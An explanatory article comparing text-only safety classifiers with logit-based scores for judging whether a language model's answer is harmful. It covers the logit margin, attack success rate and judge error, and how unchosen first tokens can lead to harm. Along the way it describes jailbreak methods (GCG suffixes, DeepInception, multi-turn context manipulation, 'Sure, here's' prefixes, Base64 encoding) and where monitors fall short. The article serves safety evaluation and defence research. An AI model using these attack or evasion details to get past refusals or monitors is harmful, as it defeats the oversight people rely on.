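# What Safety Classifiers Lose by Reading Only the Finished Response Instead of Token Logits

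## What do a text classifier and a logit trajectory each observe?

A safety classifier judges whether a language model's answer is harmful. Companies use classifiers to block harmful answers, and researchers use them to count how often a model gives one. Most classifiers read only the finished text. At each step, though, the model scored every word or word fragment it could have written next, and the text shows only the one it picked. Some researchers therefore judge safety from the scores.

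### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In the four open models that Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a study of how attacks on models unfold token by token, the vocabularies run from about 33,000 tokens to 256,000. Writing is a loop:

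1. The model processes the prompt, meaning the user's request plus any instructions the developer has put in front of it.
2. It computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the full list of them is the logit vector.
3. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.
4. A decoding rule picks one token.
5. That token joins the end of the sequence, and the loop returns to step 2 until the model picks an end marker or hits a length limit.

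Softmax gives token $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Many interfaces return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the $p_i$, and the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

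Park and colleagues write $\ell_0$ for the logit vector at the last prompt position, before the model has generated any response tokens, and $\ell_t$ for the vector the model returns just before it picks response token $t$. The logit trajectory is the sequence of these vectors, or of a score computed from them. Taken literally, these definitions make both $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ depend on the prompt alone, so "before generation" and "during generation" are less distinct than the notation suggests.

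The decoding rule in step 4 has two main kinds. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability in the toy vocabulary from 67% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%.

This matters for safety testing because one sampled answer may not be typical. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different verdicts (refuse, partial, comply) across the 20 runs. Even with greedy decoding, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes these changes to floating-point differences on the graphics processors and to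 noise in the judge.

### Text classifiers and attack success rate

A post-hoc text classifier takes the completed response, usually with the request, and returns a label of safe or unsafe, sometimes with a harm category or confidence score. The simplest classifiers search for phrases like "I cannot". Newer ones, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, are themselves language models. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails work on a complete prompt or response.

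A text classifier's output depends only on the request and the response. Much of the case for using logits rests on this limitation.

In research, the main job of these classifiers is to score jailbreaks. A jailbreak changes a harmful request, or the model's settings, so that the model complies where it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two simple cases: appending an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", and encoding the request in Base64. They define a judge $J(R;P)$ that returns 1 if response $R$ counts as a success for the attacker on the original request $P$, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, with one response per request, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of those labels:

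$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

Park and colleagues ran three attacks on each of four models, using 60 harmful prompts per combination and greedy decoding. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the judge, classified 285 of the 720 runs as successful, an attack success rate of 39.6%. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 5% to 80%. The rate was 55.0% for Llama under DeepInception, a template attack, and 56.7% for Mistral under GCG, which appends a machine-optimised suffix. Although these two rates are nearly the same, Park and colleagues argue that the models failed in different ways and that the logits reveal the difference.

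ASR has other troubles that have nothing to do with logits. It reduces each prompt to one bit, although every prompt has its own probability of success. Chouldechova and colleagues work out that a prompt with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 98%, so an attack scored on its best of many attempts will look far stronger than one scored on a single attempt. Judge errors also leak in. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected ASR is

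$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates average 60% and 46% because the errors fall differently. More samples and a better-audited judge would go a long way on both problems without a single logit.

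Numerical scores need a different metric from labels, usually AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful run scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

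An AUC pooled over unlike cases can overstate or obscure how well a score works on each. In Park and colleagues' study, the step at which refusal words first outscore compliance words has an AUC of 0.784 over all 720 runs. For GCG, the AUC is 0.987 on Llama, based on five successful attacks, and 0.519 on Qwen, which is close to chance.

### Five records of one run

Someone who wants to judge a run may hold more or less of it. In order of increasing access:

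| Record | What the observer holds | Access tier |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The request and the completed response | Black-box |
| Text prefixes | The response so far, while the model is still writing | Black-box |
| Top log-probabilities | The text plus the few likeliest tokens at each step | Grey-box |
| Full logits | A score for every vocabulary token at each step | Grey-box |
| Hidden states | The internal activations from which the model computes its logits | Grey-box or white-box |

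The tiers follow Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who proposed them for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them.

Reading a response as it is generated provides the same text as reading it once finished, only earlier. Anyone with the finished response can cut it off after the fifth token to recover what a text monitor would have read at that point, but it is then too late to intervene in the generation.

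Commercial interfaces provide top log-probabilities, a seemingly easy substitute for full logits, less freely than they did a few years ago. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates which models return them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned them for the top 20 tokens per step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not. Anthropic's Claude never returned them.

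Even the top 20 log-probabilities per step are too few for some methods. Park and colleagues' score compares a fixed list of refusal words with a fixed list of compliance words. When they kept only the top 20 tokens at each step on Llama, about 2% to 3% of the listed tokens remained, and the truncated score had almost no correlation with the full one. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't depend on fixed lists. It trains a monitor on the top 50 probabilities per step, whichever tokens they belong to, and the monitor works. The number of log-probabilities needed therefore depends on the method and has to be tested for each one.

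In practice, full logits are available to the developer and to anyone running an open-weight model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to frontier systems as often limited to a black-box interface, at the developer's discretion. Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to reverse-engineer details such as a model's hidden dimension.

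Hidden states carry even more information than logits. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the best hidden-state probe (a small classifier on the activations) averaged an AUC of 0.826 across the four models, compared with 0.744 for the best summary of the logit score. But a probe learns the internal representations of one model, and *Predict, Don't React* points out that this ties it to that model family and checkpoint.

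### When the judgement happens

The same run can also be judged at several points. A prompt-only filter acts before the model generates anything. It can catch a plainly worded harmful request, but *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk of a prompt does not determine the risk of the output, because a well-trained model refuses many harmful prompts, while a subtle rewording can draw a harmful answer from it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces a guard for model outputs, adds two other cases, conversations that escalate slowly over many turns and role-play that drifts.

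The next point for judging is just before generation, when the model has processed the prompt and computed $\ell_0$ but has not produced a response token. Judging at this point uses information about how the model processed the prompt, which is not available to a filter that reads only the prompt text.

An observer can judge a response while it is being generated, from either the text or the logits. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a range of schedules for these checks. A monitor that runs after every token can react quickly, but it uses a lot of compute and often has to judge an incomplete fragment. Running the monitor once, on the whole response, gives it full context but no way to intervene before generation ends. SentGuard falls between the two and checks at sentence boundaries.

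The post-hoc judgement comes last in that schedule. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that the user may already have seen the harmful text by then, unless the operator holds back the entire response and gives up the speed of streaming.

When a response is judged is independent of whether the judgement uses text or logits. A text classifier can run on the first ten tokens while the model is still writing, and an auditor can study stored logits a month later. If a logit-based classifier does better only because it looks earlier, the improvement comes from the timing rather than the logits.

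### Two runs with the same text

Refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, so the first step is a convenient place to look for them. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for building and evaluating dialogue systems, reports that on harmful requests Llama-3 8B gave the token "I" an average first-step probability of 0.95, while on harmless requests the leading token was "Here", at 0.26.

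Now an invented case. Two models receive the same harmful request, word for word, and their first-step probabilities are these:

| First token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 90% | 50% |
| "I", as the start of a refusal | 1% | 45% |
| Everything else | 9% | 5% |

Under greedy decoding, both models pick "Here". Suppose both then write the same harmful answer, word for word. A text classifier receives the same request and response in both cases, so it must return the same score, however well it is trained. But the logit for "Here" exceeds the logit for "I" by $\ln(90/1) \approx 4.5$ in model A and by only $\ln(50/45) \approx 0.1$ in model B.

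If the classifier's job is to judge the answer, it has not made a mistake, because the two answers are equally harmful. But its output doesn't show that model B came close to refusing and model A did not, which could matter to a developer deciding what to repair.

Repeated sampling can also reveal a model's tendency to refuse. With random sampling at temperature 1, model B would open with a refusal about 45 times in 100, and an evaluator who collected 100 finished responses would estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. Rare refusals are harder to detect this way. For model A, there is a 37% chance that 100 responses would contain no refusal. Log-probabilities have an advantage here because, as Charnock and colleagues observe, they let evaluators estimate such tendencies directly instead of by repeated sampling. Detecting the tendency is strictly impossible only when the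 evaluator has a single finished response, or any number of identical greedy ones.

Logits also give incomplete information about how a response will continue. The table stipulates that "I" begins a refusal, but in a real run it might begin "I can help with that", and the logit vector at step one does not show which. A trajectory records the alternative tokens at each step, but not the text that would have followed if the model had chosen one of them. Huang and colleagues address this by defining risk as the probability that the full response will be unsafe, given the state of the run so far. They estimate it by sampling 16 continuations from each state and judging the finished texts, so their logit-based monitor learns from judgements of text.

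Park and colleagues write that splitting a run into what the logits held before the first token and what they held afterwards is "fundamentally unavailable to post-hoc text classifiers", and they name four measurements that are unavailable for the same reason. The two-run example suggests they are right about an observer who has only one finished response. Many observers have more, such as the model's weights or the ability to run the prompt again. A classifier that cannot detect a near-refusal may also still be better at identifying harmful answers. It therefore remains open which of the four measurements are out of reach, for which observers, and whether having them would change any safety decision.

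## How is a safety score read from the logits at each token?

The logit margin at each step is the average logit of some compliance words minus the average logit of some refusal words. All four measurements that Park and colleagues call unavailable to text classifiers start from this margin. Li and Liu first used it to steer models, in a paper on jailbreak attacks.

### From two word lists to one number

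Park and colleagues use two fixed lists of English phrases. The refusal list has 26 entries, including "I can't", "I must decline" and "Sorry", along with topic words such as "policy", "illegal" and "dangerous". The compliance list has 21 entries, including "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1", "You can" and "To do this".

A model assigns logits to individual tokens, but many of these phrases are several tokens long. The method therefore runs each phrase through the model's tokenizer twice, once as written and once with a space in front, and keeps every distinct token, ignoring order. For example, "Step 1" adds "Step" and "1" to the compliance list as separate entries, and either one counts wherever the model might write it. This produces 51 refusal tokens and 52 compliance tokens for Llama, and 36 and 40 for Mistral, which has a much smaller vocabulary.

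At each step $t$, the method takes the ten highest logits within each list and averages them:

$$\mu_{\text{ref}}(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top-10 of refusal list}} \ell_t(v), \qquad \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top-10 of compliance list}} \ell_t(v).$$

The logit margin is the difference:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{cmp}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t).$$

A positive margin means the compliance words have higher logits on average than the refusal words. The ten tokens only have to be the highest in their own list and may rank thousands of places down in the full vocabulary, so an interface that returns only the top few log-probabilities doesn't supply them.

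Averaging over ten tokens is a compromise. With fewer, one spike can swing the average, and with more, the average includes many words that have no chance of appearing. Park and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 50 on Llama under one of the attacks. The average margin during the response stayed between −1.09 and −1.47, but the share of steps with a positive margin fell from 36% to 12%. Averages over many steps are therefore less sensitive to this choice than measures that depend on the sign at a particular step.

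### One step by hand

Suppose a model is about to write its first token, and these are the ten highest logits in each list. The numbers are invented.

| Refusal token | Logit | Compliance token | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 18 | "Here" | 14 |
| " can" | 12 | "To" | 13 |
| "'t" | 10 | " can" | 12 |
| "Sorry" | 9 | "Sure" | 12 |
| " cannot" | 8 | "Step" | 11 |
| "'m" | 8 | "Below" | 10 |
| " not" | 7 | "First" | 10 |
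| " unable" | 7 | "1" | 10 |
| " sorry" | 6 | "You" | 9 |
| " policy" | 5 | "Guide" | 9 |
| **Mean** | **9.0** | **Mean** | **11.0** |

The margin is 11.0 − 9.0 = +2.0, on the compliance side. But the most likely token in the table is "I", which is $e^{4} \approx 55$ times as probable as "Here". If no other token scores higher, greedy decoding picks "I", and the response probably becomes a refusal.

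The margin doesn't reflect this because each token's logit has a weight of one tenth in its list's mean, however far it is above the others. The logit for "I" would have to rise by another 20 before the margin reached zero. $S_t$ is the logarithm of a ratio of geometric mean probabilities, so nine low-probability tokens can outweigh one high-probability token.

Other researchers add up probabilities instead. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, a study of how refusals form inside a model, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) use

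$$\log\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{\ell(r)} - \log\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\ell(c)},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the refusal and compliance tokens. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two lists' total probabilities, and its sign convention is the reverse of the margin's. For the table above it comes to about 3.4 in favour of refusal. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), on models that fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, compares the two total probabilities themselves.

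The choice matters most at the first step, where one token can provide nearly all the information. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sampled tens of thousands of answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the Park study. The token "I" began 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other answers. The other answers most often began with "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). The compliance list includes "To", which came from splitting the phrase "To do this", but not "The".

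Averaging over many tokens makes more sense later in the response, because the informative word changes from one position to the next. In the Qwen2.5-7B refusals shown in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), "sorry" is the third token and the word that begins the actual refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh, so a score that tracked only "I" would miss both.

A third option is to score a refusal phrase as an ordered sequence of tokens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B begins its answer with "I can't", which is three tokens in that model. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals in the paper's data, and the score separates refusals from compliance with an AUC of 0.764. But the score applies only to the opening of a response, so it can't track changes over the rest of it.

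### From a trajectory to a summary

One response produces dozens of margins, and a comparison between responses needs something shorter. Take an invented response of eight tokens, with a margin of 2.0 before generation and then 2.0, 0.5, −1.0, −2.5, −1.5, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.5. Park and colleagues use five summaries:

| Summary | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-generation score, $S_0$ | The margin at the last prompt position | +2.0 |
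| Generation-time mean, $\bar S$ | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t$, over all $T$ response steps | −1.0 |
| First-$w$-steps mean, $\bar S_{1:w}$ | $\frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=1}^{w} S_t$ | −0.5 for $w=5$ |
| Crossing time, $t_{\text{cross}}$ | The first step $t \ge 1$ with $S_t < 0$ | 3 |
| Sign reversal | $S_0 > 0$ and $\bar S < 0$ | Yes |

The example gives $S_0$ and $S_1$ the same value because both depend only on the prompt. The published results are consistent with this. Averaged over the four models, $S_0$ predicts whether an attack succeeds with an AUC of 0.698, and the margin at step one predicts it with an AUC of 0.699.

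If a response's margin never falls below zero, its crossing time is right-censored, meaning that any crossing would come after the record ends. Park and colleagues give all censored responses the same, latest rank when they compute an AUC. Ranking them by length instead would make a long compliant answer look more compliant than a short one. Their main runs cover about 64 steps per response, so a refusal that began at token 80 would count as no crossing.

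A single negative margin may also be noise. Requiring two in a row raises the AUC from 0.784 to 0.791, but requiring three lowers it to 0.770, partly because short responses can end before three occur in a row.

Sign reversal is defined for any response, but the study computes it only for harmful prompts, because on benign prompts the sign mostly follows the format of the prompt. Raw margins differ in scale between models, so Park and colleagues rescale $S_0$ and $\bar S$ into relative positions before comparing conditions.

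### The experiment

The four open models are the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards. Park and colleagues attacked each model with multi-turn context manipulation (MCM), GCG and DeepInception, for a total of 12 conditions.

The 60 harmful prompts per condition come from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories, a little over half of them written for the benchmark (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). Each condition also has 60 benign prompts, which keep the attack wrapper but replace the harmful request. These add 720 benign responses to the 720 harmful runs. The main runs took about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

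Llama Guard judged 285 attacks successful and 435 unsuccessful. The successes are spread unevenly. Mistral under DeepInception has 48, while Llama and Mistral under MCM have three each, so any figure for those two MCM conditions is based on very little data.

The judge, Llama Guard 3 8B, is a post-hoc text classifier, the kind that reading the generating model's logits is supposed to improve on. It is also a language model with its own logits. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and its numerical score is the probability of the first token it writes, according to Azure AI's catalogue page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

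An AUC in this experiment therefore measures how well a logit score predicts Llama Guard's verdict, which only approximates harmfulness. Two members of the research team labelled 240 responses by hand, choosing many on which the automatic judges disagreed. They settled on "ambiguous or partial" for 108, and Llama Guard agreed with their label on 102 of the other 132 (77%). Agreement would be higher on an ordinary sample, because the team picked so many disputed cases. The AUC of crossing time is 0.784 with Llama Guard as the judge, 0.734 with a HarmBench classifier and 0.804 with GPT-4o, so the signal isn't specific to one judge, though its measured strength varies with the judge.

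### Why subtract one list from the other?

The refusal mean alone would be simpler, but logits rise and fall together. In the Park data, the compliance and refusal means have a correlation of 0.979. Grammar is a likely reason. "Sorry" and "Certainly" are both out of place in the middle of a sentence about something else, so both logits drop there.

Subtraction removes the common movement. If the two means vary by the same amount, with variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of their difference is

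$$2\sigma^2(1 - 0.979) = 0.042\,\sigma^2,$$

about 4% of the variance of either mean. The useful signal lies mostly in that small remainder. On an ablation subset of 11 conditions, Park and colleagues compared the parts as predictors of a successful attack, each averaged over the response:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Compliance mean alone | 0.518 |
| Shared part (average of the two means) | 0.594 |
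| Refusal mean alone | 0.622 |
| Difference (the logit margin) | 0.787 |

Interpretability researchers use logit differences for the same reason. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a sentence that could end in "Mary" or "John". Some parts of a model raise the logits of both names, and subtracting one logit from the other cancels that effect and leaves the model's preference between them. Subtraction also suits softmax, which depends only on differences between logits. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a study of unstable reasoning, therefore removes any constant shared by all the logits before comparing consecutive steps.

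The problem with using a single list is clearest in crossing time. Without a second list, zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, and the refusal-only version has an AUC of exactly 0.500, the value you get when every response has the same rank.

Part of the margin's lead over the refusal mean comes from differences between models. Some models have higher logits than others, which lowers the pooled AUC of any score that includes those offsets. Standardising the scores within each model reduced the lead from 0.165 to 0.088, which is still useful.

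Subtraction doesn't help in every condition. In the ten conditions with a separate comparison for the first five steps, the margin beats the refusal mean in nine, but the compliance mean beats the margin in three, all on Mistral or Qwen. Park and colleagues also report a lead of 0.162 over the refusal mean on all 12 conditions. That figure is less reliable than the subset comparison, which uses the same measure for the margin and the separate lists. The 12-condition figure instead compares the AUC of the margin's crossing time (0.784) with values for the separate lists that are identical to the subset's generation-time means.

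### Does the score need word lists at all?

A sceptic could suspect that any summary of the logits would do as well. Park and colleagues tested two that ignore which words are involved. One is entropy,

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. (The toy vocabulary with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% has an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.) The other is the logit norm, the length of the logit vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i \ell_i^2}$.

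On 60 Llama prompts, the margin had an AUC of 0.932, entropy 0.898 and the logit norm 0.441. Park and colleagues conclude that generic statistics do not account for the margin's performance. The logit norm is a weak baseline, though, because adding a constant to every logit changes the norm but not the probabilities. Entropy scored only 0.034 below the margin without using a word list, and 60 prompts are too few to rank the two with confidence. A score from the compliance words alone also reached 0.932 on the same prompts, so the subtraction used to compute the margin did not improve the AUC there. The word lists clearly make the score easier to interpret, since high entropy could have many causes, while a low margin points to refusal.

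Weng and colleagues ran a more demanding control on their own refusal score. They measured how much more a model's layers raise the score on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then repeated the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies. In models trained to follow instructions, one type of layer raised the refusal score 4.2 times as much as the typical control score, compared with 1.1 times in the same models before that training. Refusal words therefore have a special role in trained models, although this experiment measured the effect of layers inside the network, not how well the score predicts successful attacks.

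The five summaries might also miss information in the trajectory. To check, Park and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each input, on 13 features of the margin: $S_0$, the overall mean, three early means, the minimum, maximum, standard deviation, range, share of positive steps, crossing time, crossing time relative to length, and number of sign changes. In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.826, compared with 0.784 for crossing time alone. Using only $S_0$ and the four means gave 0.813.

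So a trained combination helps a little, though part of that gain may come from pooling the models. On harmful prompts, the average $S_0$ is between 7 and 12 for Qwen and below 5 for every other model. Attacks on Qwen succeeded 58% of the time, against 40% overall. A classifier that learned to recognise Qwen from its high scores would therefore have a higher AUC without detecting anything about the individual response.

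### What the lists sweep in

The order-free expansion puts the token " can" in both lists, because the most common refusal, "I can't", breaks into "I", " can" and "'t", while "You can" breaks into "You" and " can". The published counts are consistent with this overlap. Llama's lists have 51 and 52 tokens, 103 in total, but Park and colleagues count at most 102 distinct tokens for any model. Whenever " can" is among the ten highest tokens in both lists, as in the worked example, it cancels out.

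This loses useful information, because " can" helps distinguish refusals from compliance. Weng and colleagues chose their words empirically, by finding which tokens among the first eight of a response best separated the two. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top three refusal tokens were "'t", "I" and " can". For Qwen3-8B, they were "I", " cannot" and " instructions". The best markers differ between models, and even a word fragment such as "'t" can be among them.

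Other fragments are closer to noise. The digits from "Step 1" and "Step 2" count towards compliance in any numbered list, including a list of reasons for refusing. "Illegal" and "dangerous" count towards refusal even when a harmful answer uses them in passing.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their results are somewhat reassuring. They tried five versions of the lists on 60 Llama prompts, and the AUC of the generation-time mean stayed between 0.964 and 0.989. A version with only five entries ("Sorry", "illegal", "harmful", "Sure" and "Step 1") reached 0.978. However, few of those 60 attacks succeeded, and Llama is the model on which the margin works best. More informative checks would remove one token at a time, drop the digits, and drop the words that open a response. The researchers recommend all three for future audits.

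The lists are also in English. A refusal in Spanish or Korean would use few of the listed tokens, so the margin would measure little. Anyone applying the method to another language would first have to write and test new lists.

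## What does one finished answer leave out?

Park and colleagues name four things that a text classifier cannot compute from a completed response:

1. The pre-generation coordinate, $\text{RP}_A$. This is the relative position of the pre-generation score $S_0$: where successful attacks lie on a scale on which harmful prompts average 0 and benign prompts in the same attack format average 1.
2. The generation-time coordinate, $\text{RP}_B$, which does the same for the generation-time mean $\bar S$.
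3. Sign reversal, a positive $S_0$ followed by a negative $\bar S$.
4. Early-detection curves, which plot how well the first $k$ tokens predict the outcome as $k$ grows.

Later sections test each claim, but the reason given for $\text{RP}_B$ needs correcting now. Park and colleagues write that it requires comparing $S_0$ with $\bar S$. But they define a relative position as

$$\frac{s - h}{b - h},$$

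where $s$, $h$ and $b$ are the averages of one summary over the successful attacks, the harmful prompts and the benign prompts. For $\text{RP}_B$ that summary is $\bar S$, and $S_0$ never enters. The text still doesn't supply $\text{RP}_B$, because $\bar S$ comes from logits.

### Many trajectories, one text

The finished text keeps only one token per step. Under greedy decoding, which Park and colleagues used, that is the token with the highest logit. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token answer fits in about 210 bytes, while its full logit trajectory is 12.8 million numbers, or roughly 26 megabytes at two bytes each.

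Let $D$ be the greedy rule that turns a trajectory into text, and take two trajectories, $\ell$ and $\ell'$, with the same top token at every step. Then $D(\ell) = D(\ell')$, and for any classifier $f$ and request $x$,

$$f(x, D(\ell)) = f(x, D(\ell')).$$

If $\bar S$ is positive in one run and negative in the other, any sign $f$ predicts from the text is wrong for one of the runs.

If an answer was decoded greedily, we know that each chosen token had the highest logit at its step, but this doesn't determine the sign of the margin even at a single step. In the worked example with ten refusal and ten compliance tokens, "I" had the highest logit and the margin was +2.0. Lowering all ten compliance logits by 3 (including " can", which is also on the refusal list) leaves "I" with the highest logit but changes the margin to −0.7.

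The logits can't be recovered from the text alone, but anyone who also has the model and the exact prompt can recompute them by running the text through the model again. The same model, prompt and text produce the same logits every time, apart from rounding. If the same text has two different sets of logits, they must therefore come from different models or different prompts. Different prompts are routine in jailbreak research, where two attacks wrap the same question in different ways and the judge may read only the original question and the answer.

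A classifier can still learn about the trajectory from the finished text, because different trajectories usually lead to different texts. Exact matches between long answers are probably rare outside stock refusals.

### Order, chosen tokens and alternatives

"The text discards the trajectory" covers three separate losses, and each has a different remedy.

One is order in time. Park and colleagues make their four claims while discussing a classifier that counts words in the finished response and scores it as

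$$\frac{n_{\text{refusal}} - n_{\text{compliance}}}{n_{\text{refusal}} + n_{\text{compliance}}}.$$

A response with "Sorry" near the start and "Sure" near the end scores 0, and so does one with the two words swapped, although the first may have shifted to compliance and the second to refusal. The score discards the order of the words, but a classifier can still recover it from the text. By scoring successive prefixes, the classifier can produce its own detection curve. The claim about early-detection curves therefore holds for curves of a logit score, but not for early detection in general.

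The probabilities of the chosen tokens are a real loss from the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t).$$

If a model gives each of twenty tokens a 90% probability, it will write that exact response about 12% of the time. At 50% each, it would write it about once in a million tries. Someone who sees only the text can't tell which case applies, and so can't say whether a harmful answer was typical or a fluke. Huang and colleagues criticise text guardrails for this reason. Recording the probability of each token would supply the missing information.

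Knowing the probability of the chosen token would not reveal the alternatives. If that probability was 40%, the other 60% might belong to different ways of beginning the same refusal, or to a single token that opens a harmful answer. Park and colleagues list three ways a successful attack can unfold: signs of refusal appear briefly and are then suppressed, appear too late, or never appear. A late refusal may show up in the text, but the text contains no trace of a refusal that was almost chosen at every step.

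### Harm behind the openings a model did not choose

To see what would have followed the tokens a model did not choose, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, generated continuations of alternative first tokens. They define the branch risk of a token $v$ on a prompt $x$ as the probability that a judge $J$ labels the response $Y$ harmful, given that $Y$ starts with $v$:

$$h_x(v) = \Pr[J(Y)=1 \mid X=x,\ Y_1=v].$$

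To estimate it, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the prompt and list the 100 first tokens with the highest logits.
2. Force the response to begin with one of these tokens, then let the model write up to 384 more by random sampling at temperature 0.8. At each step, the sampler considers only the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.
3. Do this 100 times for each first token. The share of responses that the judge labels harmful is the estimated branch risk.

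They average the results in two ways. The decoder-weighted score, $\sum_v \pi(v \mid x)\,h_x(v)$, weights each branch by the probability $\pi$ that the decoder picks it. The unweighted mean treats all 100 branches alike. The two can differ greatly, as in this invented case with three openings:

| First token | Probability | Branch risk |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 96% | 0.00 |
| "The" | 3% | 0.10 |
| "Here" | 1% | 0.90 |

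The decoder-weighted score is 0.003 + 0.009 = 0.012, while the unweighted mean is 0.33.

Zhou and Wang ran the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench on three open models, first with no attack. They then selected the prompts whose top opening led to no harmful responses in 100 continuations, and searched the other openings for a branch with a risk of at least 0.5.

| Model | Prompts with no observed harm at the top opening | Of these, prompts with a high-risk branch in the top 100 |
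|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 64 | 34 (53.1%) |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 94 | 64 (68.1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 87 | 30 (34.5%) |

An evaluator could read 100 harmless answers to a request, all starting with the model's most likely opening, even though a different first word would have led to a harmful answer more than half the time.

Most of these branches are very unlikely. On Gemma 4's plain prompts, the mean risk is 0.142 unweighted, but 0.0354 when each opening is weighted by how likely the decoder is to pick it. The top opening alone averages 0.0351. Only six of the 100 prompts had any observed harm at the top opening, so that average comes entirely from those six. The weighted score is nearly the same, which suggests that most of it comes from those six prompts too. Branches outside the sampler's 95% cut-off get no weight because the decoder never picks them.

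The risky branches on a plain prompt matter less because attacks mostly don't work by pushing a model into them, at least in the nine attacks that Zhou and Wang tried. They took the attacked prompts whose top opening was high-risk and checked whether the same opening had already been high-risk on the plain prompt. It had been in 18.8% of cases for Gemma 3, 13.4% for Gemma 4 and 10.4% for Qwen 3.8. On Gemma 4, about three quarters of these openings were not in the plain prompt's top 100. The branches on a plain prompt are therefore a poor guide to how an attack will get through.

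Branch risk is more useful to someone who can change how the model picks its first token. Zhou and Wang steered the decoder towards safer openings by subtracting 32 times the estimated branch risk from each first-token logit. Averaged over all nine attacks, the decoder-weighted score fell from 0.468 to 0.234 on Gemma 3, from 0.234 to 0.119 on Gemma 4, and from 0.079 to 0.010 on Qwen 3.8. Relative to its risk, Qwen therefore had safe openings left under attack far more often than either Gemma model, which one response per prompt would not have revealed. Zhou and Wang present the procedure as a diagnostic, not a defence to deploy. It needs 1,600 trial responses, 16 for each of 100 tokens, before the model answers a single prompt.

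The measurement also relies heavily on finished text. Logits supply the list of openings and their weights, but the risk of each branch is an average of a text judge's verdicts. The judge is Qwen 3.8, which is also one of the three models under test, and it is instructed to count even a vague or incorrect attempt to comply as harmful. Finding zero harmful responses out of 100 is compatible with a true risk of up to about 3%. The full protocol requires up to 10,000 generations per prompt. With ten versions of each request (one plain, nine attacked) and three models, the total across all requests is as many as 30 million.

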